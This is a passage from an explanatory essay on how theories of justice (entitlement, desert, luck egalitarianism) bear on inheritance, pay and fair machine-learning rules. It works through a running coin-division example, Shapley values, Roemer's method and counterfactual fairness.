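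Luck egalitarians consider the same transfer from the heir's side. Ana did not choose her parents, so her 40-coin advantage over Chloe is brute luck, however hard her parents worked. If the tax on that advantage is meant to give people a fair start, it should, awkwardly, be higher for an heir of 20 than for one of 60, since money that arrives early can shape much more of a life.

The giver's right may not extend past death. Jennifer Bird-Pollan (2012), in *Nozick, Libertarianism, and the Estate Tax*, argues that Nozick's premises do not support property rights after the owner's death. Critics reply that the state does not gain a right to tax an estate just because neither the dead nor their heirs have a right to it. Steiner goes further than Bird-Pollan and treats the property of the dead as unowned, so that everyone has a claim to a share. A right to bequeath is different from a right to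 inherit, and Iain Brassington (2019), in *On Rights of Inheritance and Bequest*, notes that few philosophers have examined what kind of right either would be.

Miranda Fleischer (2023), in *Death and Taxes*, defends inheritance taxes to libertarians who accept a small state. Many of them think that people should pay for the state in proportion to how much they benefit from it, and they measure that benefit by income. Fleischer argues that someone who inherits a million dollars should pay as well as someone who earns it, because both can spend or save the money under the same legal protection. She would tax the recipient, not the estate. She adds that classical liberals, who accept a somewhat larger state, have further reasons to tax inheritances, because these taxes can limit hereditary political power and stop rich families from shielding their members from market competition.

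John Stuart Mill also distinguished giving from receiving. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he defended people's freedom to leave their whole estate to heirs of their choice. But he proposed a limit on how much any one person could inherit, which would prevent a rich parent from leaving everything to one child.

Nozick later changed his mind about inheritance. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he wrote that passing fortunes down for generations produces continuing inequalities that seem unfair. A bequest expresses the giver's care for someone, but after two generations the money may go to a person the original earner never knew. He proposed subtracting from each estate whatever its owner had inherited. In Bruenig's example, a man who inherited $5,000 and leaves $8,000 can pass on only $3,000. Richard Salsman, writing in the *Independent Review*, describes the proposal as an endorsement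 of inheritance taxes. Nozick did not break with libertarianism completely, and said in 2001 that rumours of his "apostasy" were much exaggerated.

The early twentieth-century Italian theorist Eugenio Rignano had already proposed a graduated version, in which the tax rises each time the same wealth passes to a new generation. Daniel Halliday revives it in *Inheritance of Wealth* (2018), combining the luck egalitarian concern about unearned advantages with a social egalitarian concern about unequal standing between people. Under this tax, a parent may leave most of a new fortune to a daughter, but the state takes much or all of what remains when she leaves it to her son. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Halliday succeeds in combining the two kinds of egalitarianism, but finds that his other main positions don't depend on the combination.

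Suppose Ana takes her 180 coins under the product rule, adds the 30 she never invested, and dies with 210. She had inherited 60 coins from her parents, who had earned them. The table shows what she could leave to an only child. It uses a cap of 100 coins for Mill and invented tax rates of 20 percent on new wealth and 80 percent on inherited wealth for Rignano.

| Proposal | Ana's child receives | What happens to the rest |
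|---|---|---|
| Nozick in 1974 | 210 | Nothing is left over |
| Nozick in 1989 | 150 | The state takes 60 |
| Rignano | 132 | The state takes 78 |
| Mill | 100 | Ana can leave 110 to other people |
| Steiner | 0 | All 210 return to the common pool |

Both Rignano's tax and Nozick's later rule need a record of which wealth was inherited. In the table, Ana invested 30 inherited coins and turned them into 180, and the extra 150 count as entirely her own. Nozick admitted that this is only a rule of thumb, because inheriting money makes it easier to earn more.

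### How people weigh givers against heirs

*Inherited Inequality and the Dilemma of Meritocracy* (Freyer and Günther, 2023) tested how Americans respond to this conflict. The researchers recruited 43 people in Germany to do a dull computer task, moving sliders, and put them in pairs with $10 to divide. Some workers earned money for themselves and others for a friend who did nothing. In one version, everyone had to complete 20 rounds and a random draw set the initial split. In the other, people chose how much to work, up to 40 rounds, and the split matched their efforts.

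The researchers then asked 543 Americans with no stake in the outcome whether to change the splits. Someone who wants rewards to follow effort faces a conflict when the money goes to friends. Fairness to the workers favours the friend of the person who worked harder, but fairness to the friends favours an equal split, since neither did anything. If the workers completed eₓ and eᵧ rounds, the model gives the first worker's friend the share

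s = α × eₓ / (eₓ + eᵧ) + (1 − α) × ½,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness to the workers. If one worker completed 10 rounds and the other 30, a person with α = 1 would leave the friends with $2.50 and $7.50, and a person with α = 0 would give each $5.

When luck had set the split, participants removed about 80 percent of the inequality, whether the money went to workers or friends. When effort had set the split, they removed about 5 percent of it between workers and 8 percent between friends. In the example, an 8 percent correction would only raise the poorer friend's share from $2.50 to $2.70. Just 3 percent of participants rewarded effort between workers but split the money mostly equally between friends.

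These results suggest strong support for a giver's right to pass on earnings, but much less for a right to pass on money gained by luck. A system built on this view would need to know how the giver got the money, which is usually harder to find out than how much the heir received. The experiment involved small sums and a single transfer between friends, so it can't show what people think of a fortune passed down to a third generation. Support may also depend on the relationship between giver and recipient. Freyer and Günther compare their results with an experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2022), in which workers had to give all their earnings to one of two strangers and knew only the strangers' hobbies. Participants in that experiment redistributed about as much as when chance had set the amounts.

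The study classified 21 percent of participants as libertarians because they mostly left the split between workers unchanged, whether it was earned or due to luck. Nozick's theory doesn't require leaving it unchanged. The workers had taken part knowing that somebody else's decision could affect the payments. If those were the terms, a participant could choose an equal split without violating anyone's entitlement.

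### Family wealth in credit scoring and admissions

Someone who accepts inheritance can still object to a system that gives rich families better loans or university places. Ana's parents were entitled to give her 60 coins but not a place at a public university, so their bequest can't justify an admissions model that raises her score because her family is rich. Under Nozick's theory, a private university that owns its places could sell them, provided it keeps its agreements with donors and students.

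By the same reasoning, a private lender may consider family wealth, since it is lending its own money. The designer should still separate what applicants own from what their relatives own. Ana can secure a loan with her 30 spare coins, but not with her parents' savings unless her parents agree to guarantee the loan. Without that guarantee, a credit score can use the savings only to predict repayment. If earlier injustice kept some families from building wealth, using family wealth as a predictor prolongs the effects of that injustice, and even a Nozickian has a reason to want rectification.

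Luck egalitarians object to a model that favors applicants for their family's wealth, even when that wealth was justly acquired and transferred. Removing family wealth from the model's inputs may not help much if an address or a school predicts it. Using family wealth to award financial aid is different, because it then lowers an applicant's priority.

Credit can also multiply an inheritance. Suppose a lender offers 30 coins without interest to anyone who can put up 30 as security. Only Ana can, because Ben and Chloe have invested everything. If she invests the loan at her multiplier of 6, she produces 180 coins, repays 30 and keeps 150. Nozick's later rule would still subtract only the 60 coins she inherited, so she could leave the whole gain to her child.

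## Desert rules: rewarding contribution, effort or sacrifice

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, desert claims usually take the form S deserves M in virtue of B, where S is a person, M is the treatment they deserve, and B is the desert base. To program a rule based on such claims, someone has to choose B, measure it for every claimant and decide how much of the good each unit of B should earn.

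Records of ownership can't show what anyone deserves, because heirs can be entitled to money they don't deserve. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich grandchild who treated him badly and nothing to a poor one who was kind to him.

### Three bases in the running case

Aristotle thought that shares should be proportional, so that someone who is twice as deserving receives twice as much. If bᵢ measures the base for person i and R is the amount to divide, then person i receives

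xᵢ = R × bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ).

Applied to the 360 coins, the three usual bases for economic rewards give different divisions:

| Base | What the system measures | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (product rule) | Coins produced | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Effort (investment rule) | Coins invested | 135 | 135 | 90 |
| Sacrifice (relative-investment rule) | Fraction of own wealth invested | 72 | 144 | 144 |

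Under the relative-investment rule, Ana counts half as much as the others because she risked half her wealth and they risked all of theirs. This only roughly resembles rewarding effort, since nobody in the example does any work.

The first division matches the libertarian default, but for a different reason. If the three had agreed in advance to an equal split, a contribution theorist could accept that the agreement binds Ana and still think she deserves 180.

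It is doubtful, though, that Ana deserves 180 coins even on the basis of contribution. The political philosopher David Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, thinks that people deserve credit only for results they intended and brought about through their own powers. Ana's multiplier of 6 was luck. Crediting everyone with the average return of 4.5 coins per coin invested gives 135, 135 and 90, the same as the investment rule. The product rule would be easier to defend if Ana's high multiplier came from skill at choosing investments.

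Thomas Mulligan, a philosopher who thinks that income should follow merit, goes further and holds that nobody deserves the income from an inheritance. The three inherited all 80 coins they invested, so his view seems to imply that none of them deserves the proceeds.

Rewarding effort or sacrifice also has problems. A gardener who tirelessly weeds an empty bed doesn't deserve a larger share of the vegetables, so Miller counts only effort intelligently directed at a valuable result. Mulligan adds that people often work hard now so that a task will take less effort later. If pay depended only on present effort, a trained worker would earn less than an untrained one for the same job.

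Rewarding sacrifice suits cases where someone gives up something for others, and some organ-allocation systems give past donors extra points. But a sacrifice that is large for the person making it can be almost useless to everyone else. Suppose Chloe had inherited and invested a single coin, which became 3. The three people would then have 303 coins in total, and the relative-investment rule would give Chloe 121.2, the same as Ben, who produced 120. Some burdens also deserve no reward. In Mulligan's example, a racist who hates working beside Black colleagues suffers real distress, but he doesn't deserve higher pay for it.

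### When there is too little to go round

The proportional formula always divides exactly what is available. Other desert theories assign each person an absolute amount, so the total may exceed the supply. Kuppler and colleagues describe the aim of a desert rule as minimising the absolute difference between what people deserve and what they have. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe deserve 180, 120 and 60 coins, but 60 of the 360 coins disappear. Any division of the remaining 300 that gives nobody more than they deserve leaves a total shortfall of 60, so by this measure giving Chloe nothing is as good as spreading the loss. Minimising the squared differences would take 20 coins from each person, leaving 160, 100 and 40. A proportional cut would leave 150, 100 and 50.

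Using desert scores as weights is riskier still. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith deserves 10 units of wellbeing and has none, while Jones deserves 20 and already has 100. If a system multiplies each unit by the recipient's desert score, another 10 units count for 100 points if they go to Smith and 200 if they go to Jones. The system therefore gives them to Jones, who already has five times what he deserves. A system that instead deducts points for the gap between what each person has and what they deserve would give the units to Smith.

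### Measuring contributions to a joint product

In the running case, each person's investment produced a separate return, which isn't true of most work. Suppose Ana and Ben open a workshop. Alone, Ana would make goods worth 60 coins and Ben would make goods worth 20, but together they make goods worth 120.

Economists often measure contribution by marginal product, the extra output a person adds when everyone else is already working. Together, Ana and Ben produce 120 coins. Without Ana, output would fall to 20, so her marginal product is 100. Without Ben, it would fall to 60, so his is 60. Paying both their marginal products would take 160 coins, 40 more than they produce, because working together creates an extra 40 coins and this method credits the whole gain to each of them. If they got in each other's way and produced only 70 together, Ana's marginal product would be 50 and Ben's 10,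 leaving 10 coins unallocated.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. The Shapley value imagines people joining the group one at a time, records what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | 60 | 60 |
| Ben, then Ana | 100 | 20 |
| Average | 80 | 40 |

The two averages add up to 120. For n people, let v(G) be what a group G could produce. The Shapley value of person i is

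φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the group of people who arrived before i.

The Shapley value is the only method that meets four conditions: it divides the whole output, gives equal shares to interchangeable people, gives nothing to anyone who never adds anything, and, if the group runs two separate projects, gives each person the sum of their shares in each. These conditions favour contribution over effort and sacrifice. Someone who works all day without adding to any group's output gets nothing, and two people who add the same amount get the same pay even if one of them found the work much harder.

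Other methods also divide all 120 coins. Scaling down the marginal products proportionally gives Ana 75 and Ben 45, while dividing the coins in proportion to what each could make alone gives them 90 and 30. A designer who has decided to reward contribution still has to choose among these methods.

The Shapley value also rewards ownership. In Mulligan's example, a capitalist owns tools that two workers need. With the tools, one worker makes $10 worth of goods and two together make $17. Neither tools nor labour can produce anything alone. The capitalist's Shapley value is $9 and each worker's is $4. Mulligan thinks the owner deserves this return if they bought the tools with income they deserved. But the calculation gives the same $9 to an owner who inherited the tools and never worked.

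The calculation is slow for large groups because n people can form 2ⁿ possible groups, which is 1,024 for ten people and more than a billion for 30. A program can instead average over a few thousand random orders, which gives a good approximation. Missing data is usually a harder problem. A manager who has only seen Ana and Ben work together knows that they make 120 coins, but not what either would make alone. Trying people in different teams can help, as long as the work and other conditions stay similar.

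Market pay may not reflect what people deserve, even though it gives every job a price. Miller recounts the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's objection that when more people offer the same service, its price falls, but this doesn't seem to make any one of them less deserving. Monopolies can also push pay above what a service is worth.

### Rawls's objection and three replies

Rawls denied that anyone deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society. He also argued that the character a person needs to make an effort depends largely on family and social circumstances "for which he can claim no credit." Ana, for example, may work harder than Ben because her parents taught her to. The objection therefore applies to rewarding effort as well as contribution.

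Critics usually reconstruct the argument in three steps: people deserve something on the basis of a feature only if they deserve the feature itself; nobody deserves their talents or their capacity for effort; so nobody deserves the income that these bring. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon says the first step misreads Rawls. Many replies concentrate on that step, whether or not Rawls held it.

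Miller rejects this argument because he thinks that a person with undeserved talents can deserve a reward for choosing to develop them and using them to benefit others. The person must control their performance, but not everything that made it possible. Miller also points out that most people don't believe desert requires such complete control, and Rawls wanted his theory to fit people's considered judgments. According to *Is Desert in the Details?*, Miller follows David Hume in appealing to common-sense morality, in which it doesn't matter how people acquired the qualities that make them deserving.

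George Sher, who defended desert in a 1987 book, also denies that people must deserve whatever makes them deserving. He thinks justification can stop at something like effort, because people's capacities for effort are equal enough that the less gifted can still achieve things by trying. This is a factual claim, and it gives less reason to compare people by effort when illness or extreme poverty greatly reduces someone's capacity for it. Wu gives a related answer in a thesis, arguing that what matters is people's exercise of effort, not their ability to exert it.

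Mulligan concedes more to Rawls. He agrees that luck weakens claims of desert and that a privileged upbringing is a matter of luck, and he would counter that advantage with equal opportunity. But he denies that people are lucky to have their genes. He relies on Saul Kripke's argument that a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. A child born with other genes would not have been Ana, so Ana could not have won or lost a genetic lottery.

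*Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?* gives two answers to Mulligan. First, even if people's talents aren't a matter of luck, the demand for them is. Interest in chess boomed after the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, and the best players could earn much more from the same ability. Second, nobody is responsible for their genes, whether or not they could have had different ones. The paper argues that luck weakens desert because people aren't responsible for what luck brings them.

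The second answer is harder for Mulligan to rebut, since it would apply even if demand never changed. But it assumes that people can deserve things only on the basis of what they are responsible for, which some philosophers dispute. For example, diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food seem to deserve compensation, though they did nothing to cause their illness. Neither answer refutes Miller, who never claimed that talents were free of luck.

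A system needs to measure different things depending on whether Miller or Rawls is right. On Miller's view, a pay system should remove windfalls and can then reward contribution without further adjustment. Someone persuaded by Rawls would also have to remove the effects of talent and upbringing. The economists John Roemer and Marc Fleurbaey have tried to make this kind of separation precise.

### How a little luck decides large contests

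The economist Robert Frank simulated contests in which skill made up 98 percent of each entrant's result and randomly assigned luck made up 2 percent. With 1,000 entrants, the most skilled person won only 22 percent of the time, according to InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth*. With 100,000 entrants, the most skilled person won 6 percent of the time.

Large contests attract many people with nearly the same high level of skill, so a small difference in luck is enough to separate them. Someone with a skill score of 99 and a luck score of 50 gets 98.02 points and loses to someone with scores of 98.5 and 90, who gets 98.33. Frank described a similar hiring contest to The Hustle and said that the most talented or hardest-working candidate would very rarely win.

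The 2 percent is an assumption, so the simulation can't show how much luck matters in real careers. The winners are still highly skilled, and the problem is mainly with rules that give everything to whoever comes first. If those two entrants divided 100 coins in proportion to their total points, luck would change each share by only about a fifth of a coin. A job can't be split, but an employer could treat candidates with nearly equal scores as tied and draw lots.

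### Proxies for merit in hiring and pay

Employers can rarely observe merit directly, so they use proxies such as degrees, previous employers, sales figures and supervisors' ratings. A degree from an expensive university may show ability, but it may also show that the applicant's parents had money. In that case, scoring the degree highly rewards family wealth, which neither Miller nor Mulligan regards as a desert base. A proxy can be accurate for one purpose and wrong for another, as with the health-care program that predicted costs.

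Hiring models also tend to predict future performance. On the usual view, people can't deserve something now because of what they will do later, so a desert base could be an applicant's record of good work but not a forecast of next year's sales. Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman and David Schmidtz, allow future performance to count. An employer who hires the person with the best forecast could also defend the decision as efficient, without appealing to desert.

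Noise is a further problem in pay systems. Suppose one salesperson sells 110 units in an average month and another sells 100, but chance makes each person's monthly sales vary with a standard deviation of 20 units. If these fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the weaker seller will sell more in about 36 percent of months, so a monthly bonus for the top seller would often go to the wrong person. Averaging over a year reduces the chance of a wrong ranking to about 11 percent.

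Statisticians often deal with noise by pulling an individual's score towards their group's average. This usually makes predictions more accurate, but it fits badly with desert. Under the widely accepted "aboutness principle", people can deserve things only because of facts about themselves. Suppose a model gives equal weight to a person's record and the group average. Someone with a record of 130 gets an estimate of 115 if their group averages 100, but only 105 if it averages 80, so they lose 10 points because of what other people did.

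Ratings also need a meaningful scale. Suppose two employees rated 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 share a bonus of 120 coins in proportion to their ratings. They receive 40 and 80. If the firm relabels the scale 0 to 4, their ratings become 1 and 3, and they receive 30 and 90 for the same work. Before using the proportional formula, the firm needs a reason to believe that a rating of 4 represents twice the merit of a rating of 2.

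It is even harder to tell who did what in a team. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Michael Boylan about two puzzle makers. One finishes a puzzle that is already 80 percent complete, while the other starts from nothing and completes 80 percent. People often credit the one who finished, even though that person did much less. The Shapley value wouldn't necessarily correct this. If two people worked on the same puzzle and it had value only when finished, each would get half the credit because both were equally necessary, even if one had placed four times as many pieces.

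Once an employer announces a pay formula, employees may also be entitled to the pay it specifies, whether or not they deserve it. A salesperson who meets a target because a competitor's shop burned down can still claim the bonus. The employer can change the formula for next year but shouldn't withhold this year's payment because the sales were lucky.

### Which base the state may enforce

A firm can tell applicants what it rewards and let them decide whether to work there. A state has less freedom, because its citizens disagree about what deserves a reward and can't easily leave. Kuppler and colleagues note the objection that enforcing a controversial view of desert may be paternalistic. They add that some bases for desert may be reasonable to enforce even if some citizens reject them.

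Miller thinks people could agree on an abstract principle, such as rewarding valuable contributions, while each society decides what it values. He would also apply desert mainly to institutions. The state could remove discrimination and monopolies, which predictably leave people with more or less than they deserve, without scoring each citizen's desert. But he accepts that hiring committees and people who set pay have to judge desert more directly, so software that does their work would have to as well.

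Scanlon doubts that desert can justify unequal economic benefits. If the rules of a just institution give some people more, he thinks something other than desert must explain why those rules are just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that citizens may deserve to live under such rules because they need them to flourish. This makes need a basis for desert, so the theory differs less from views based on need.

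An employment agency that wanted to reward past contributions would have to decide which contributions count and how much. Suppose it has one training place and two applicants. A man has done 12 years of paid work, and a woman has done five years of paid work and spent 15 years caring for her parents. He gets the place if only paid work counts, but she gets it if a year of care counts as half a year of paid work, because her total is then 12.5 years.

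## Luck egalitarian rules: separating circumstances from choices

Miller thinks people can deserve a reward for using talents they did nothing to earn. Luck egalitarians disagree, so a system built on their view must sort the causes of each person's position into circumstances and choices, then remove only the effects of circumstances. Philosophers disagree about which causes count as choices, and economists have proved that in many cases no rule can fully remove the effects of circumstances while preserving the effects of choices.

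### From Rawls to Cohen and Arneson

Rawls did not make choice the test of a fair inequality. He gave effort no separate reward because he saw no way to discount for the good fortune behind it. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, G. A. Cohen (1989) finds this hard to reconcile with Rawls's view that people should pay for their expensive tastes because they had some part in forming them. If people are partly responsible for both their effort and their tastes, it is odd to give them nothing for extra effort but make them pay the full cost of an expensive taste.

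In 1981, Dworkin proposed that society should compensate people for differences in their material resources and their mental and physical capacities, but not for differences in their tastes. To set the amount of compensation, he imagined people buying insurance before they know whether they will have a disability. The state then charges everyone the average premium through taxes and pays the average benefit to those who have the disability. If one person in 100 has it and the average policy would pay 20,000 coins, everyone pays 200. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of lecture notes, objects that nobody actually bought this insurance, so it is unclear how it could turn brute luck into option luck, and that the average policy might not cover a disabled person's needs.

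Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, argues that people should have equal opportunities for welfare, which he defines as the satisfaction of their considered, self-interested preferences. He pictures a decision tree for each person entering adulthood, showing every choice they could make, the likely outcomes and the choices that follow. Opportunities are equal if everyone's best path offers the same expected welfare, everyone's second-best path does too, and so on. If two people with equal trees gamble and one loses, the loser has no claim to compensation. But people differ in how well they know their options, choose among them and stick to a decision. Arneson thinks those who are worse at this should have better options, unless they are responsible for being worse.

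Cohen thought welfare and resources were each too narrow a measure. He imagined a man with paralysed legs who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. Cohen would give him a wheelchair even if he is cheerful, and medicine for the pain even though his arms work well. He therefore argued for equal access to "advantage", which includes both welfare and resources.

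Cohen also disagreed with Dworkin about which disadvantages deserve compensation. He would not pay for Louis, who trained himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret. But he would subsidise Paul, who loves photography, can't afford it, and couldn't help hating fishing, a cheaper hobby. Dworkin's theory gives Paul nothing, because it treats his problem as a matter of taste. Cohen thought compensation should depend on whether people are responsible for a disadvantage, whatever kind of disadvantage it is. Miller notes that Cohen's last major book allowed choice, fault or desert to justify an inequality. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) credits the name "luck egalitarianism" to Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of the view.

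### Where the line falls in the running case

All these philosophers could agree that the 360 coins should reflect choices and not brute luck, and still divide them differently:

| What counts as brute luck | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (product rule) | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| The multiplier (investment rule) | 135 | 135 | 90 |
| The multiplier and the inheritance (relative-investment rule) | 72 | 144 | 144 |
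| All of this and the willingness to invest | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The first row fits if the three knew the multiplier was uncertain, faced the same odds and could have kept their coins. In that case, investing was a gamble and the multiplier was option luck. Dworkin accepts the results of such gambles, but only among people who started with equal resources, and these three did not.

If the multiplier was brute luck, Ana and Ben should receive the same because they invested the same amount. If the inheritance was brute luck too, the system has to estimate what each person would have invested with an equal start. The relative-investment rule assumes each would have invested the same fraction of their inheritance, so Ana would still have put in half. But perhaps she wanted to invest 30 coins whatever she inherited. With an equal inheritance of 36⅔ coins each, she would have invested 30 while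 Ben and Chloe invested everything, and her share would be about 105 coins instead of the 72 she gets under the relative-investment rule.

The last row follows if upbringing also explains why Ana held back half her money. Cohen admits that his view may entangle political philosophy in the problem of free will. He replies that choices can be more or less genuine, and that the more relevant information someone had when choosing, the less they can complain about the result. A system could follow him by treating a choice as, say, 60 percent genuine, but somebody would have to justify the number.

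Researchers have used the label "liberal egalitarian" for rules that separate circumstances from choices in different ways. Cappelen and colleagues use it for the investment rule, but in a later investment game, where an AI designed the rule, it refers to the relative-investment rule. Cappelen and colleagues gave every participant 300 Norwegian kroner to start with, so the two rules produced identical divisions in their experiment. They estimated that 38.1 percent of their 96 business students were liberal egalitarians, 43.5 percent strict egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. These figures can't show which of the two rules the students would have chosen if some had started with more money than others.

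### Roemer's method

The economist John Roemer proposed that each society decide democratically what counts as a circumstance. The rest of his method is a procedure:

1. Sort people into types, so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances.
2. Measure each person's effort, which here means everything they are responsible for, and rank people within their own type.
3. Treat people at the same rank as having made the same effort, whichever type they belong to.
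4. Choose the policy that brings the outcomes of different types as close together as possible at each rank. If strict equality would leave everyone worse off, make the worst-off type at that rank as well off as possible.

Roemer compares ranks within each type because a type's typical level of effort is itself a circumstance. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four job applicants, in which sex is the circumstance and years of education are the effort. Alice has five years and Anna three, while Ben has seven and Bob five. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have the same job prospects. Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice, although they have the same education.

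Let F(u | c, π) be the distribution of outcomes u among people of type c at rank π. Roemer's condition is then

F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π) for every rank π and any two types c and c′.

If the absolute level of effort replaces π, Alice has to be compared with Bob instead. Heidari and colleagues call that version Rawlsian.

Usually no single policy is best at every rank, so the designer has to compromise. Heidari and colleagues follow one of Roemer's suggestions and maximise the average outcome of the worst-off type, partly because it is easy to compute. This can work against the original aim of giving people at the same rank equal outcomes, whatever their type. Suppose there are two types and two ranks. Policy A gives one type 0 coins at the low rank and 10 at the high rank, and gives the other type 10 and 0. Policy B gives everyone 4. Policy A scores higher on this measure because both types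 average 5 coins, even though the two types never receive the same amount at the same rank. Roemer also suggests taking the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank and averaging these over the ranks. Policy A then scores 0 and policy B scores 4.

The method also needs many people in each type. Ana, Ben and Chloe have three different inheritances, so each would be the only person in a type and would rank both highest and lowest in it.

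### What machine learning adopted

Heidari and colleagues treat a predictive model as the policy and a person's morally irrelevant features as their circumstances. They define a person's advantage as u = a − d, where a is the benefit the person gets from the system's decision and d is the benefit they should get given what they are responsible for. People with the same d should then have the same prospects of u.

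This condition becomes a different common group fairness metric depending on what is assumed about d. If everyone has the same d, it requires equal selection rates. If d is the true outcome, so that everyone who will repay a loan is equally deserving of one, it requires equal error rates. If d is the model's own prediction and a is the true outcome, it requires calibration. Heidari and colleagues compare this last assumption to drunk driving, where drivers are legally responsible for the risk they took even if they were lucky enough not to crash. On this reading, the metrics conflict because they rest on different moral assumptions, and a designer seldom has reason to want both equal error rates and calibration.

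Heidari and colleagues also trained models to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities. A method that kept prediction errors similar for mostly white and mostly non-white communities left the disadvantaged group with much lower average utility than their own measure did. They made up the utility functions, so the result illustrates what a badly chosen metric can do but doesn't estimate real harm.

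In *Fair Equality of Chances*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people with an equal claim should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. The metric built on a claim differentiator, J, makes the same comparison, and for a luck egalitarian J would stand for what people are responsible for. The principle covers only socially important groups such as sexes or ethnicities. If a model's mistakes happen to favour people born on odd dates, the outcomes are unjust, but the procedure isn't unfair to any such group. A luck egalitarian would still object, since nobody chooses their birthday. A system can therefore satisfy the principle while brute luck decides many individual cases.

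### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, allowing for everything that group membership would have changed in their life. If Ŷ(a) is the prediction for a person in group a, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the system would have made had they been in group a′, then

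P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where X is what the system knows about the person. Nobody can observe the second life, so the designer needs a causal model of how group membership affects people.

Suppose that, according to the model, discrimination reduces every woman's education by two years. As a man, Alice would have had seven years, like Ben, so the system should make the same prediction for both. Roemer's method also matches Alice with Ben. The two approaches agree if a circumstance changes everyone's effort without changing how they rank, and if the underlying willingness to make an effort is the same in each group.

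Roemer's method and a causal model can disagree if the circumstance affects people differently. Perhaps discrimination reduced Anna's education by five years and Alice's by only one. Without it, Anna would have had eight years and Alice six. Roemer's method would still rank Alice above Anna, whereas a correct causal model would put Anna first. But an employer would rarely have good evidence for such a detailed model, and Roemer's method requires only the observed years of education.

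Counterfactual fairness also does not correct for most luck. It removes only the effects of the features the designer lists, such as sex, so inborn talent can still influence the prediction unless it is listed too.

### Full compensation against neutral reward

A designer who knows exactly which factors are circumstances and which are choices still faces a conflict between full compensation and neutral reward, which Walter Bossert and Marc Fleurbaey analysed in the 1990s. Full compensation requires that people who make the same effort have the same final income. Neutral reward requires that people in the same circumstances pay or receive the same transfer, so that the state neither rewards nor penalises their choices.

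In a four-person example, each person's income is their multiplier times their effort. One person has each combination of multiplier (1 or 3) and effort (10 or 20), so the incomes are 10, 20, 30 and 60 coins. Equal pay for equal effort requires a transfer of 10 coins from the person with 30 to the person with 10, and a transfer of 20 coins from the person with 60 to the person with 20. Neutral reward requires the same transfer for everyone with the same multiplier, so no rule can satisfy both requirements here.

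Moving money between effort levels doesn't help. Full compensation requires a 20-coin difference between the transfers to the two low-effort people and a 40-coin difference between the transfers to the two high-effort people. Neutral reward requires these differences to be equal. The conflict disappears only if luck adds the same amount to income at every effort level. If the incomes were 10, 20, 30 and 40, a 10-coin difference in transfers at each effort level would satisfy both principles.

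Economists have proposed two compromise rules. **Conditional equality** keeps neutral reward but compensates fully only at one reference level of effort. The system calculates what each person would have earned at that level, makes up the difference from the average, and applies the same transfer regardless of the person's actual effort. **Egalitarian equivalence** keeps full compensation. The system calculates what each person's effort would have earned with one reference multiplier, then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone to balance the budget.

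| Rule | Multiplier 1, effort 10 | Multiplier 1, effort 20 | Multiplier 3, effort 10 | Multiplier 3, effort 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference multiplier 1 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference multiplier 3 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

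The payouts depend heavily on the reference value. Under conditional equality with a reference effort of 20, the low-effort person with the lucky multiplier ends up with 10 coins and the low-effort person with the unlucky multiplier ends up with 30. Under egalitarian equivalence, ten extra units of effort earn 10 coins if the reference multiplier is 1 and 30 coins if it is 3. The distinction between luck and choice doesn't determine which reference value is right.

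The same decision is implicit in the investment rule, which is egalitarian equivalence with a reference multiplier of 4.5, the average return in the running case. With Chloe's multiplier of 3 as the reference, the division would be 130, 130 and 100 coins. With Ana's multiplier of 6, it would be 140, 140 and 80.

### When circumstances shape choices

Roemer's method assumes that people should not be penalized for low effort when bad circumstances discouraged them. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) tested whether Americans make this allowance. He hired online workers to collect email addresses, and a lottery set their pay at either 50 or 10 cents per task. A sample of 653 adults from the general population then saw a pair of workers, one paid at each rate, and could redistribute the pair's earnings.

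In one version, the workers learned their rate only after they had finished, so the lottery could not affect how hard they worked. In the other, they knew their rate from the start, and those with the high rate completed an average of 16.8 tasks, compared with 5.0 for those with the low rate. Participants in both versions judged the same set of possible task counts.

Without redistribution, the low-paid worker would have received 31.9 percent of the money on average. Participants raised this to 44.1 percent when the workers had not known their pay rates and 43.6 percent when they had. They corrected for the unequal pay but not for its effect on effort, and the estimate rules out an extra allowance for that effect of more than 0.8 percentage points. Participants slightly overestimated how strongly pay affected effort, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. Reminding them of the effect just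 before they decided made no difference.

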